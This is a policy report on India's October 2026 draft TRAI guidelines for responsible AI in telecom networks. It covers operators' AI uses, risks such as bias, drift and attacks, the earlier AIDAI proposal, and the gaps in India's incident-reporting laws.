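# India's draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecom networks (TRAI, October 2026)

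## The regulator, the operators and the AI in India's telecom networks

On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in telecom networks and services. Comments were due by 27 November. According to the official statement, which Prokerala carried in *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), TRAI wants telecom companies to consistently apply the India AI Governance Guidelines, a national set of principles for AI.

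The draft covers "operators", meaning licensed telecom service providers and other bodies authorised to build, run, maintain or expand a network. *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the draft's four main requirements for them. Each operator's board, or an equivalent body, would approve an internal AI policy. Under that policy, the operator would class each of its AI systems as high, medium or low risk. People would oversee the systems. The operator would also record every AI incident, roughly an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or contributes to harm or disruption, and report the serious ones to TRAI. None of these proposals is binding yet.

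### Four public bodies

TRAI is a statutory regulator. It oversees tariffs, service quality and unwanted commercial calls, and it advises the government on licensing.

The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), part of the Ministry of Communications, licenses the operators and makes rules under the telecom statutes. It also runs its own anti-fraud tools, including the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator, which rates suspicious mobile numbers as medium, high or very high risk. Banks and payment firms can then delay or decline transactions linked to those numbers. Financial institutions have credited the tool with preventing potential frauds worth over ₹1,400 crore (14 billion rupees) since its launch in May 2025, according to the Department of Telecommunications (2026).

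The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for general AI policy. In a release from the government's press office (Press Information Bureau, 2025), Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official who also heads the government's IndiaAI programme, said that one committee drafted the national guidelines and opened them to public comment, and a second reviewed the responses and refined the text.

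CERT-In is the national computer emergency response team. Organisations must report cyber incidents to it, and it coordinates the technical response.

A single event can fall to all four bodies, even though their responsibilities are clearly divided on paper. If an intruder tampered with the AI that manages traffic in a city's mobile network and thousands of calls dropped, the event would be a cyber incident for CERT-In, a service failure for TRAI, a problem with a licensee for DoT, and a test of its AI principles for MeitY.

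### The operators and their size

Four companies carry practically all of India's mobile traffic: the private operators Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel and Vodafone Idea, and the state-owned Bharat Sanchar Nigam Limited (BSNL). The table gives TRAI's figures for the end of October 2026. The totals for Jio and Airtel come from Makhana Mornings' *Airtel and Jio* (2026), and those for Vodafone Idea and BSNL from Business Standard's *Vodafone Idea held on to 200 million user mark in October* (2026). The market shares and machine connections come from Baburajan's *Airtel Beats Jio in Mobile Subscriber Additions in October 2026* (2026).

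| Operator | Mobile connections (million) | Market share | Machine connections within the total (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Jio | 513.71 | 39.34% | 28.52 |
| Bharti Airtel | 496.91 | 38.05% | 91.00 |
| Vodafone Idea | 200.4 | 15.35% | 24.30 |
| BSNL | 94.7 | 7.26% | 5.06 |

India had 1.306 billion mobile connections in total. Someone with two SIM cards counts twice, and, as Makhana Mornings points out, the totals include SIMs inside devices such as payment terminals and vehicle trackers. These device SIMs make the most difference to Airtel's figure. Without them, Jio has about 485 million connections and Airtel about 406 million, which widens the gap between them from 17 million to about 79 million.

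Jio and Airtel together hold 77.39 per cent of India's mobile connections. This concentration matters for AI governance. If either company uses one model across its whole network, a mistake in that model can affect more than a third of the country's connections.

### What the operators use AI for

In this report, an AI system is software that learns from data how to turn inputs into predictions, recommendations or decisions. Older network software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as "if the load passes 80 per cent, raise an alarm". Because an AI system derives its rules from past examples, it can detect patterns that nobody thought to write down, but its behaviour is also harder to predict.

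Indian operators use such systems to run the network and to deal with the people who use or abuse it.

Operators use AI in their networks mainly to forecast traffic, allocate capacity and predict faults. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) describes typical cases: AI can predict a sudden rise in mobile data traffic in an area and help the operator assign more capacity there, and it can detect equipment faults before they interrupt service. In January 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, TRAI held an event on AI in telecommunication with a government technology-parks agency (TRAI, 2026). IT Voice reported that participants discussed how predictive maintenance, traffic optimisation and anomaly detection let operators act before a failure. Airtel told investors that it uses AI to plan its network and manage energy at its cell sites, according to TelecomTalk.

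Operators are clearly moving towards greater use of AI, but there are few figures on how much of their networks it controls today. In *AI becoming integral to how networks are designed, experienced*, published by The Hitavada, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said that AI is already delivering self-optimising networks, predictive maintenance and better energy efficiency, but he gave no figures. *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators* (Baburajan, 2026) discusses each of the four companies and mostly describes what AI "can" or "could" do for them.

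For spam and fraud, however, both TRAI and the operators publish counts. India already had a system for registered telemarketers, built on a shared digital ledger (the "DLT" platform) that checks commercial messages and calls against each customer's preferences. In December 2025 it blocked an average of more than 75 million messages and calls a day, according to the Department of Telecommunications (2026). But most of the complaints concerned unregistered callers who bypassed the ledger by using ordinary ten-digit numbers. The large operators added AI to catch these callers by their behaviour.

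According to TRAI (2026), the operators' AI systems flagged 22.99 billion of 721.79 billion incoming calls as suspected spam in the quarter to June 2026, or about 3.2 per cent. They also flagged 1.44 billion of 836.31 billion text messages, or about 0.2 per cent. On 23 June the operators began sending warnings to the most likely offenders, and they sent over 243,000 within a week.

Airtel's filter, which it launched in September 2024, is the best-documented example. It looks at how often a number calls or texts, how long the calls last and how the sender's usage compares with known spam, and it checks links in text messages against a central list of malicious ones. GSMA's *Bharti Airtel*, a case study by the mobile industry's trade association, puts the daily load at over 1.5 billion messages and 2.4 billion calls. The system weighs more than 250 parameters, the company's chief regulatory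 officer said in *Airtel flags 71 billion spam calls since AI filter rollout*. By February 2026 Airtel counted more than 71 billion spam calls and 2.9 billion spam messages since the launch, and nearly 30,000 fraud attempts stopped each day, as reported in *Airtel showcases AI solutions to prime minister at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). (TelecomTalk gives 9 billion messages, which is hard to square with the company's other statements.)

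There is some evidence that this flagging reduces harm. Cybercrime incidents on Airtel's network had fallen by 14.3 per cent by June 2025 compared with the period before the launch, according to data from I4C, the government's cybercrime coordination centre, reported in Telco Magazine's *Why Airtel’s AI Cuts Customer Fraud Losses in India*. But this is a before-and-after comparison on one network, and police action, bank controls or public warnings could account for part of the fall.

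TRAI now wants operators to govern their AI carefully, but it has also ordered them to use AI in this way. A direction of 27 February 2026 requires the operator that receives a call to run an AI-based detection system and, within two hours, to pass any number it flags to the operator where the call began, as Indian Infrastructure reported in *TRAI directs telcos to share AI-based spam data on DLT platform*. TRAI did not require blocking, after operators objected to its draft proposals. Two weeks after issuing the direction, it proposed writing the AI requirement into its regulations on commercial calls, according to the industry body DSCI.

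The remaining uses involve customers directly. Free Press Journal reports in *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory* that Jio and Airtel use AI to identify customers, but it gives no figures. Chatbots answer routine queries. An identification system that wrongly rejects someone could leave that person without a phone connection, which is more serious than the time wasted when a chatbot misreads a question about a bill.

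### One control loop, step by step

Moving capacity between cells shows how such a system works. A cell is the area that one set of antennas serves, and it can carry only a limited amount of traffic. Neighbouring cells overlap, so a phone near the border can use either. The simplified example below uses invented numbers for two cells of equal capacity, cell A beside a cricket stadium and neighbouring cell B.

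1. *Measurement.* Every few minutes the base stations report how busy they are. At half past six, A is using 60 per cent of its capacity and B 30 per cent.
2. *Prediction.* A model built on months of such reports, and perhaps on the match calendar, forecasts demand for seven o'clock: 110 per cent of capacity in A, and still 30 per cent in B.
3. *Decision.* The operator has set a ceiling of 85 per cent for any cell. The software therefore plans to shift traffic worth 25 points from A to B, which should leave A at 85 and B at 55.
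4. *Action.* The software changes the settings that govern when a phone switches from one cell to the other. Phones near the border move to B sooner than they otherwise would.

The base stations then measure again, and the loop repeats. The new measurements reflect the last action, so the system is partly reacting to its own changes. When this works well, it corrects errors within minutes, but errors can also compound from one round to the next.

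An operator can run the same loop with or without a person who looks at the plan after step 3 and approves it. Leaving the person out is obviously tempting when there are thousands of cells and a new plan every few minutes.

### Three ways for the loop to fail

TRAI warns that any of three dangers could weaken the resilience of the network, above all in its critical parts. EconoTimes lists them as biased results, shifts in model behaviour and deliberate attacks, while Free Press Journal lists algorithmic bias, unexpected model behaviour and cyberattacks. The two lists differ slightly in meaning, since a model can behave unexpectedly without its behaviour having shifted.

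**Bias** is systematic error that falls more heavily on some people or places than on others. It can enter the loop at the first step, because the data record what people used, not what they would have used with better service. In a village where mobile data has always been slow, for example, people have given up on video, so the base station measures little demand. The model then forecasts little demand, the software gives the spare capacity to somewhere busier, and the service stays slow. The next measurements seem to confirm the forecast. This can happen when every step works as designed and no engineer has decided to neglect the village.

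Spam filters carry a similar risk, because a clinic that makes hundreds of short reminder calls to patients can look like a spammer by call frequency and duration. Airtel recognised the risk that its filter would flag legitimate businesses, according to GSMA. In a September 2026 speech covered by The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), Lahoti said that wrongly marking a legitimate customer or business as harmful can disrupt its service, damage its reputation or deny it access. Even a good filter can do harm at this scale. If one in a hundred of the calls flagged in the June quarter was legitimate, about 230 million calls were wrongly flagged.

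A common cause of **unexpected behaviour** is model drift, a change in a model's accuracy or behaviour as the data it receives departs from the data it was built on. Suppose a metro station opens beside cell B. The unchanged model, built on the old pattern, still forecasts 30 per cent, while the true figure is now 70. The software moves 25 points to B as before, which takes it to 95 per cent, far over the ceiling. Someone who regularly compares forecasts with what happened can easily detect this kind of drift, which is otherwise easy to miss.

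Two programs that each work correctly can also interfere with each other. An energy-saving program might put part of cell B to sleep because it predicts low traffic that evening, just as the capacity software moves the stadium crowd's traffic to B. Testing each program alone would not reveal the problem.

**An attack on a model** is a deliberate attempt to corrupt it or make it produce wrong outputs. Someone who controls many phones could generate false traffic in one cell, so that the loop adjusts neighbouring cells for a crowd that does not exist. Over a longer period, an attacker could tamper with the records the operator uses to train the model. Spammers can use a simpler method, spreading their calls over many SIM cards so that no single number looks suspicious. An intruder who gains control of step 4 can bypass the model and send their own settings to the base stations through the same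 channel. This is an ordinary break-in, but automation extends its reach because one channel may govern a whole region.

Lahoti's speech included two practical tests for such failures. The first is whether staff can quickly override a wrong decision. At the stadium, this would mean that an engineer can cancel the shift from A to B before calls begin to drop. The second is whether the service continues when the AI function is unavailable. If the forecasting software crashes at half past six, this would mean that both cells keep carrying calls on their ordinary settings, even if they are more congested than they would be with the software running.

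## From a telecom policy goal to a proposed national AI authority, 2018–2023

India's telecom policy first treated AI as a way to improve networks. The National Digital Communications Policy of 2018, the government's plan for the sector, included a goal of using AI and big data to improve service quality, spectrum management, and the security and reliability of networks. On 6 June 2019, DoT asked TRAI for recommendations on that clause. TRAI's *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), released on 20 July 2023, called for a regulator for AI in every part of the economy, not only telecom.

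TRAI said it had delayed because the technology was still evolving and it needed time to study other countries' practices, which were also at an early stage. It held a two-day online conference with operators and suppliers in August 2020 but began the formal consultation only two years later. TRAI's *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022) appeared on 5 August, and two extensions moved the deadline for comments to 4 November.

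Many of the questions were practical, covering data, skills and computing power. But TRAI also asked in question 11 whether a telecom body or one shared with other sectors should check compliance with AI requirements, and in question 12 which law could create it. TRAI was already leaning towards a new institution, writing in the consultation paper that an authority might be necessary and that a new law would probably have to establish it. Twenty-two organisations and individuals commented, one sent counter-comments, and TRAI held an open online discussion in February 2023.

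### What operators and others told TRAI in 2022

Reliance Jio (2022) opposed a new regulator. It argued that AI was at too early a stage for legislation, which could stifle innovation. Operators were already subject to licence conditions and to rules on consumer protection, cybersecurity and competition, so Jio considered the remaining risks in telecom "minimal". It said each existing regulator should deal with AI in its own field.

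To guide them, Jio proposed an expert body without statutory powers, with members from industry, universities, the law and government. It would write principles for responsible AI, watch for new risks and help each sector's regulator apply the principles. The government had recently withdrawn its data protection bill, and Jio asked TRAI to wait for a new one, a framework on non-personal data, and then the advisory body and its principles before recommending anything.

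Jio's licence allowed it to use customers' personal data only for the purposes it was collected for. With no suitable data protection law in place, Jio called this limit the biggest roadblock to AI in the country. A new law could protect customers and give operators a clearer way to use customers' data with their consent.

Jio took the risks of AI seriously in general, though it thought them small in telecom. It warned that biased systems could exclude people from services and that attackers could poison a model's data. It recommended that developers document their data and the system's decisions, that people oversee high-risk systems, and that each system have a fallback, such as switching to fixed rules or asking a human operator before continuing. TRAI's chairman put a similar test to operators in 2026, asking whether the service continues if the AI stops working.

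Other respondents disagreed about how much and what kind of regulation AI needed. DSCI and the software industry association NASSCOM argued in a joint submission that a universal definition of AI would be counterproductive because the term covers such different applications. TRAI summarized the comments without naming the respondents. One wanted the regulator to intervene only after a demonstrable market failure that harmed consumers and was clearly due to AI. Some wanted duties only for high-risk uses, such as those affecting access to food, water, health care or credit. A few supported a common institution for all sectors, and one preferred a coordination mechanism to a regulator.

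The companies gave these views in 2022 and may well hold different ones now. The deadline for comments passed less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the written submissions mostly did not cover the debate that followed. TRAI wrote its recommendations in the months after the release and responded to that debate, citing both ChatGPT and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

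### The 2023 recommendations

TRAI recommended that the government immediately create an independent statutory authority, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI). AIDAI would have made regulations on the responsible use of AI. It would also have defined the principles of responsible AI, decided which uses they applied to, and written model governance frameworks and ethical codes for public and private bodies.

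In other areas, AIDAI would mainly have advised the government, including on the accreditation of laboratories that test AI products, the country's needs in skills and computing, and the enforcement of AI rules. TRAI's list of functions does not mention fines or a power to order a company to withdraw a harmful system, so it is unclear how AIDAI would have enforced its regulations.

Much of the list concerns data. AIDAI would have overseen the digitisation, sharing and sale of data across the country, and proposed ways to bring state governments, local bodies and private companies into a national data policy. It could also have set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

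The rules would have depended on risk. TRAI wanted high-risk systems that directly affect people to meet legally binding obligations before deployment. Its examples of high-risk uses were law enforcement, education, employment, credit and health care. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots would have had lighter duties, mainly transparency, and minimal-risk systems would have had few or none.

AI in telecom networks does not fit neatly into this scheme. An AI check that refuses someone a SIM card would probably have counted as high-risk, since TRAI named facial recognition among the systems that need strict compliance. Software that moves capacity between cells near a stadium is harder to classify because it can disrupt thousands of calls but makes no decisions about individuals.

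TRAI took its principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. There are five:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

In a sample table, TRAI applied all five to high-risk uses and only transparency to low-risk ones. Taken literally, the table would not require accountability for low-risk uses such as chatbots. TRAI called it only suggestive and left AIDAI to work out a better one.

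The principles were to apply throughout a system's life, from design, development and validation to deployment, monitoring and refinement. The later stages matter because a model that passed every test before launch can still drift.

TRAI also adopted the idea of a multi-stakeholder advisory body, but attached it to the new regulator that Jio had opposed. Six ministries and departments, including DoT and MeitY, would have had seats on the body. The other members would have been four people from industry, two from academic and research institutes, a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and up to two others. No seat was reserved for consumers, although the binding rules were meant to protect people directly affected by AI.

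TRAI answered the original question about telecom in a later chapter. It recommended that DoT use AI to detect threats to network security, handle customers' grievances and check whether people held more mobile connections than the rules allow. It also asked for changes to the law and to licences so that it could direct operators to monitor bulk messages automatically and catch spam. In February 2026, TRAI ordered operators to run AI-based spam detection, so this part of the report had a clearer successor than AIDAI did.

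### Why a telecom regulator proposed a regulator for the whole economy

TRAI (2023) argued in its covering letter to the communications ministry that AI affects health care, finance, transport, education and many other sectors, and that a framework for telecom could not be considered in isolation. In the recommendations, TRAI added that many risks of AI fall outside every existing regulator's jurisdiction. Its examples ranged from biased algorithms to existential risks from a future superintelligence.

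TRAI also doubted that companies would regulate themselves adequately. It pointed out that voluntary codes are hard to check and that the government cannot directly enforce them.

These are good reasons for common rules with legal force, but they do not show that India needed a single new authority. Existing regulators could apply common principles in their own sectors, as TRAI described Britain doing. In 2021 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, wrote that sector regulators could continue to oversee AI in their fields for the time being. Some had already started. In 2019 the securities regulator, SEBI, told stockbrokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used so that it could build an inventory of them. The case for AIDAI is weaker in telecom, which already has a regulator, than for uses of AI that no regulator covers.

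In November 2022, TRAI recommended a statutory council to oversee the digitisation and sale of data, with some responsibility for AI and data ethics. In 2023 it proposed to rename this council AIDAI and expand its role, which explains all the data functions on the list.

TRAI added that too many statutory bodies cause confusion, and that it should do AIDAI's work itself under an amended TRAI Act. The "independent statutory authority" would in practice have been the telecom regulator with a much larger remit. In the press release, TRAI (2023) set out AIDAI's functions over several pages but left out this proposal. A law firm's summary on The Legal 500, a directory of lawyers, includes it.

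Putting AIDAI inside TRAI would have avoided the cost of a new organisation, but it made the proposal harder to defend. TRAI's experience was in telecom, and it would have had to judge AI that diagnoses patients or refuses loans. The arrangement would not have removed the overlap with financial or medical regulators, although TRAI expected AIDAI to collaborate with them. Some respondents had warned in 2022 that overlapping institutions would add avoidable costs. TRAI also wanted MeitY to be responsible for AI, so TRAI's expanded staff might have had to answer to MeitY on AI and to the communications ministry on telecom.

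### What became of AIDAI

When the recommendations came out, Analytics India Magazine reported that MeitY was already working on its own norms. Two years later, on 22 August 2025, TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, said that the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to Asianet Newsable's *TRAI Chief Lahoti* (2025). He added that MeitY had started projects with research bodies and educational institutions on how to test whether AI systems are trustworthy.

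The India AI Governance Guidelines, released in February 2026, provide for an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee and an AI Safety Institute, according to PIB, the government's press office. PIB does not name AIDAI among the new institutions. The government seems never to have formally rejected TRAI's proposal, but it gave much of AIDAI's proposed role to other bodies.

TRAI turned to what operators should do themselves. According to The Pioneer, Lahoti said at a September 2026 event held by COAI, the operators' association, that companies should assess risks, keep logs of AI decisions and test models before deployment. TRAI released the draft guidelines about six weeks later.

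### What the 2026 draft kept and dropped

The table compares the 2023 recommendations with the October 2026 draft, as EconoTimes, Free Press Journal and Prokerala describe it.

| | 2023 recommendations | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in all sectors | AI in telecom networks and services |
| Who classes the risk | AIDAI, after public consultation | Each operator, under a policy approved by its board |
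| Basis for the risk class | Mainly the direct effect on people | Importance to the network and services, financial and operational outcomes, effects on consumers |
| Before use | High-risk systems must meet binding requirements | A designated officer approves every system, after assessments |
| Principles | Five, from the OECD | Seven, from the India AI Governance Guidelines |
| Outside advice | Multi-stakeholder body | None reported |
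| AI incidents | No reporting duty | Operators record all incidents and report serious ones to TRAI |
| Data | National framework for sharing and selling data | Each operator's own data governance |

TRAI still wants stricter duties for higher-risk systems, and checks before and after deployment. But it has moved the decision about which systems are risky from a public authority to the companies that use them. An operator knows its network far better than AIDAI could have, but it also has an interest in choosing a lower risk class if a higher one brings more work.

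The new basis for the risk class suits telecom better because the stadium software would now be assessed for its importance to the network, whether or not it makes decisions about individuals.

Two of the draft's main duties have no counterpart in the 2023 list of recommendations. The first is to report incidents. The second would make operators directly answerable for anything that goes wrong with AI they buy, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). In 2023 TRAI was designing an authority that would write rules later, so it had less reason to go into this detail.

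The draft drops the legally binding obligations, at least for now. Press accounts of the draft also do not mention the national data framework, the sandboxes or laboratory accreditation.

India's choice of regulator has ended up closer to what Jio wanted in 2022 than to what TRAI recommended in 2023. The government published national principles and provided for an expert committee, and TRAI is now applying the principles to telecom. But Jio had also argued that existing licences and laws already dealt with most of the risks in telecom. TRAI evidently disagrees, since its draft would require every operator to set up a new committee, approve each AI system before use and record everything that goes wrong.

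## What Indian law already made operators report, and what it left out, 2022–2025

Jio argued in 2022, with some justification, that existing law already dealt with many of the risks. Operators had to report cyber incidents to CERT-In, and over the next three years the government added rules on reporting telecom security incidents and breaches of personal data. But India still had no comprehensive AI law in 2026 (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Operators therefore had to report an AI failure only if it was also an incident covered by those rules, such as a cyberattack or a data breach.

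### Three reporting duties

| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act 2000, with the CERT-In Rules of 2013 and Directions of 2022 | Any of 20 listed types of cyber incident | CERT-In | Six hours after noticing the incident or hearing of it | One year in prison, a fine of ₹1 crore (10 million rupees), or both |
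| Telecommunications Act 2023, with the Telecom Cyber Security Rules of 2024 | An event with a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security | The central government, through DoT | Six hours, with further details within 24 hours | ₹5 crore for a severe breach of an operator's authorisation |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, with its rules of 2025 | A breach of personal data | The Data Protection Board and the people affected | Without delay, with a full report to the Board within 72 hours | ₹200 crore |

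The CERT-In Rules (Government of India, 2014), issued under the Information Technology Act, required companies to report cyber security incidents "within a reasonable time". CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) set a six-hour deadline. According to the law firm Linklaters, they also increased the number of incident types that companies must report from 11 to 20. The last type covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activity affecting AI and machine-learning systems.

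CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), which have no legal force, explain that this type of incident covers attempts to make a model malfunction, for example by feeding it deceptive data. They also limit the six-hour deadline to listed incidents that involve a severe attack on public information infrastructure, a data breach or leak, or a danger to people's safety, or that are large-scale or very frequent. The company can send what it knows within six hours and the rest later. It cannot pass the duty to a supplier by contract.

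The maximum fine for ignoring the Directions was ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) until 30 November 2023, when an amendment raised it to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees), according to MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023). CERT-In's FAQs give the old figure. The amending law also provides for its fines to be revised every three years, according to *Summary Jan Vishwas Bill 2026* (2026) by the legislative research body PRS, so the maximum may have changed again at the end of November 2026. Prosecutions are unlikely to be common, because a committee of senior officials, including one from DoT, reviews each case before CERT-In goes to court, and CERT-In has said it will use the power when a company deliberately fails to comply.

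The government counted about 2.4 million security incidents handled by CERT-In in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026).

The six-hour rule still stood in 2026. CERT-In repeated it in May in a blueprint on AI-assisted attacks, according to a summary on Mondaq. On 4 November, five days after TRAI published its draft, CERT-In issued guidelines on auditing AI systems that call on government bodies and companies to report all AI-related security incidents within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). Audits should also cover bias and fairness, but the reporting requirement is for security incidents. It is unclear whether the guidelines are binding. They do not give their legal basis, a start date or the consequences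 of ignoring them, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out.

**DoT.** The Government of India's *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Rules, 2024* apply only to telecom. Their short definition of a security incident is fairly broad because it includes potential risks. Operators must file a follow-up report within 24 hours, with details such as the number of users affected, the area and the duration. Separate rules also set a six-hour deadline for reporting security incidents in critical telecommunication infrastructure, the parts of the network that the government designates as vital. In October 2025 the government amended the cyber security rules, mainly to cover businesses that identify their customers by phone number.

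The penalty is less clear than CERT-In's. The Telecommunications Act sets a penalty of up to ₹5 crore for severe breaches of an operator's authorisation terms, but it is not obvious how severe a breach one late report would be.

**Personal data.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act has by far the largest penalty, but its reporting duty had not started by the end of 2025. The government published the final rules in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to prepare for most of them. The law firm CMS still describes personal data protection as governed by the older Information Technology Act. In the meantime, an operator that leaks its customers' data has to tell CERT-In, whose list of reportable incidents includes both data breaches and data leaks.

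### What Agarwal and Nene counted as an AI incident

In September 2025, about a year before TRAI's draft, Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene argued in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that all three laws miss a large class of AI failures. Agarwal works at DoT and Nene at an institute under the Ministry of Defence, so the criticism came from inside the government.

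They define a telecommunications AI incident as an event, circumstance or malfunction that involves an AI system in a telecom network or service and leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
- unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
- bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
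- harm to people, property or the environment

The cause can be malicious or accidental. "Degradation" covers service that has worsened but not stopped, and "circumstance" covers a lasting condition with no clear beginning.

Agarwal and Nene considered using an existing definition instead. The EU's AI Act counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and they argue that this would exclude most of what goes wrong in a telecom network. Their argument is good for disruption, but the EU definition also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the OECD's covers violations of human rights. Bias in a network might qualify under either definition if it amounted to unlawful discrimination.

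Their own definition, by contrast, is too broad. It counts bias and unpredictable outcomes as results in themselves, with no minimum level of harm. Almost any model has some bias, and a single wrong traffic forecast is arguably an unpredictable outcome. If operators had to report everything the definition covers, the regulator would receive an enormous number of trivial reports.

The paper gives 22 examples of AI incidents. Five are also cybersecurity incidents, such as an attacker using misleading inputs to get past an AI-based intrusion detector. Another five involve personal data, such as a chatbot disclosing private information. The other twelve involve neither cybersecurity nor personal data. In one, a model schedules network reboots for the busiest hours. In another, a maintenance system misses a hardware fault. In a third, an AI system puts repairs in the wrong order after an outage,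 so the people who most need service wait longest.

### Worse service that still works

The paper's central example is a biased model that gives one group of people consistently worse service, though the service still works. The residents of the village described earlier, where the capacity model wrongly treats years of poor service as low demand, could be such a group.

Suppose phones in the village get 3 megabits per second in the evening, while phones in a similar village nearby get 12 (both numbers are invented). In the first village, calls connect, messages arrive and web pages load slowly, but video lessons keep stopping. After two years of this, an engineer compares the two villages, finds the cause and tells the operator's management. Does the operator have to report the finding to anyone?

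CERT-In's list of reportable incidents does not cover a village left with slow internet by an AI model that is doing what its engineers built it to do. The list's AI category requires an attack or malicious or suspicious activity. The CERT-In Rules also impose a more general duty to report cyber security incidents, but such an incident must violate a security policy, which the rules define as documented rules and processes for protecting information and computers. Slow internet in a village does not violate such a policy.

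The CERT-In Rules have a second, looser term, "cyber incident", which can include an adverse event that undermines public confidence. If newspapers reported the village's slow service, a lawyer could argue that it had become a cyber incident. Agarwal and Nene quote this wording but do not pursue it. The argument would probably not help the villagers, because the six-hour reporting duty covers only the 20 listed types of cyber incident.

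DoT's rules don't require operators to report a village's slow connection either. The reporting duty covers only events that pose a real or potential risk to telecom cyber security, and a slow connection gives an attacker no new way into the network.

The data protection Act would not require a report either, even after May 2027. The model may need only traffic totals from each base station, which are not personal data. If it did use personal data, such as each phone's location, the operator would have to report only a breach that compromised the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the village, nobody has stolen, changed or lost any data.

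TRAI's rules on service quality, which Agarwal and Nene do not examine, come closer. Operators have to send TRAI regular measurements, such as the rate of dropped calls. But these are mostly summaries for a large area with millions of users, so one slow village is easy to miss. The measurements also don't show causes, so TRAI could see that an area had poor service but not that a model was steering capacity away from some of the people there.

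So the paper's claim holds for its central example. The operator in the village could correct the model or leave it unchanged without telling any public body.

### Which AI failures the existing rules do catch

The village example favours Agarwal and Nene's argument because it involves no attacker, leak or outage. The next table applies the rules to it and five other failures. The last column shows the legal position once the data protection duty has started.

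| AI failure | CERT-In | DoT | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker corrupts the records that train a traffic model | Yes | Yes | Only if this compromises personal data |
| A chatbot shows one customer another customer's details | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| A faulty model shuts down a city's network, with no attacker | Doubtful | Perhaps | No |
| A spam filter blocks a clinic's reminder calls | No | No | No |
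| Model drift slowly worsens service across a region | No | No | No |
| A biased model gives one village slower service | No | No | No |

The rules cover attacks well. An operator that finds someone tampering with its training data must report the tampering to both CERT-In and DoT within six hours.

They also cover some accidents. Under CERT-In's FAQs, a data leak is the release of sensitive, confidential or protected data into an untrusted environment, and it can result from a configuration mistake or user error. The chatbot incident therefore counts as a data leak, even though nobody attacked the chatbot.

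The reporting rules are least clear about outages that no attacker caused. Agarwal and Nene accept that CERT-In's definition of a cyber incident is broad enough to include a complete network outage caused by AI. But the types of incident that companies must report are almost all attacks, intrusions, fraud and losses of data. An operator whose own model shut down a city's network could argue that it had nothing to report to CERT-In, so the gap may be wider than the paper suggests.

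TRAI partly fills this gap. Since March 2024 it has required operators to report an outage that affects a whole district for more than four hours, whatever the cause. TRAI would learn of the worst outages caused by AI, but only because of their size. If a faulty model cut off a few neighbourhoods for three hours every evening, the operator would not have to report it under this rule.

An operator may not know at first whether a failure is an attack or an ordinary fault. A model that suddenly sends traffic to the wrong cells looks much the same whether an attacker has corrupted it or a new metro station has changed demand. CERT-In's list includes suspicious activity, so a cautious operator might report within six hours and discover the next day that the cause was drift. Some ordinary AI failures probably reach CERT-In this way. Slow failures are less likely to, because they rarely look suspicious.

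Personal data is more complicated than the paper's three groups imply, because some AI failures can break the law without triggering a report. One of the paper's data protection examples is a model that infers customers' habits without a lawful basis. That may well be illegal under the 2023 Act, but it is not necessarily a breach the operator has to report, because the data may never have left the operator's systems or lost its accuracy.

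Agarwal and Nene also criticise the existing system for focusing on immediate response and neglecting long-term learning, but this criticism is less convincing. CERT-In's legal functions include collecting, analysing and sharing information about incidents, and its rules let it publish general trends without identifying those who report. It has the power to learn from incidents, but the reports it receives mostly omit ordinary AI failures.

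### The remedies they proposed

Agarwal and Nene argued that India could close this gap without a general AI law. Most of their eight recommendations would build on existing telecom rules.

The paper's main proposal is to require operators to report high-risk AI incidents, as the paper defines them, under the Telecommunications Act. The government could first test this in a regulatory sandbox, which the Act allows. Customers could also report incidents voluntarily.

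An existing body would receive the reports, keep an anonymised database and penalise operators that failed to comply. Agarwal and Nene suggest either TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which sets technical standards. They warn against choosing a government department, which might lack expertise or have a conflict of interest. The engineering centre is part of DoT, so their warning favours TRAI.

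Two of the recommendations would apply before anything went wrong. Operators would assess the risk of each AI system at fixed intervals and before major upgrades. The government's compulsory tests of telecom equipment, which now focus on matters such as electrical safety and interference, would also cover the fairness and robustness of any AI in the equipment.

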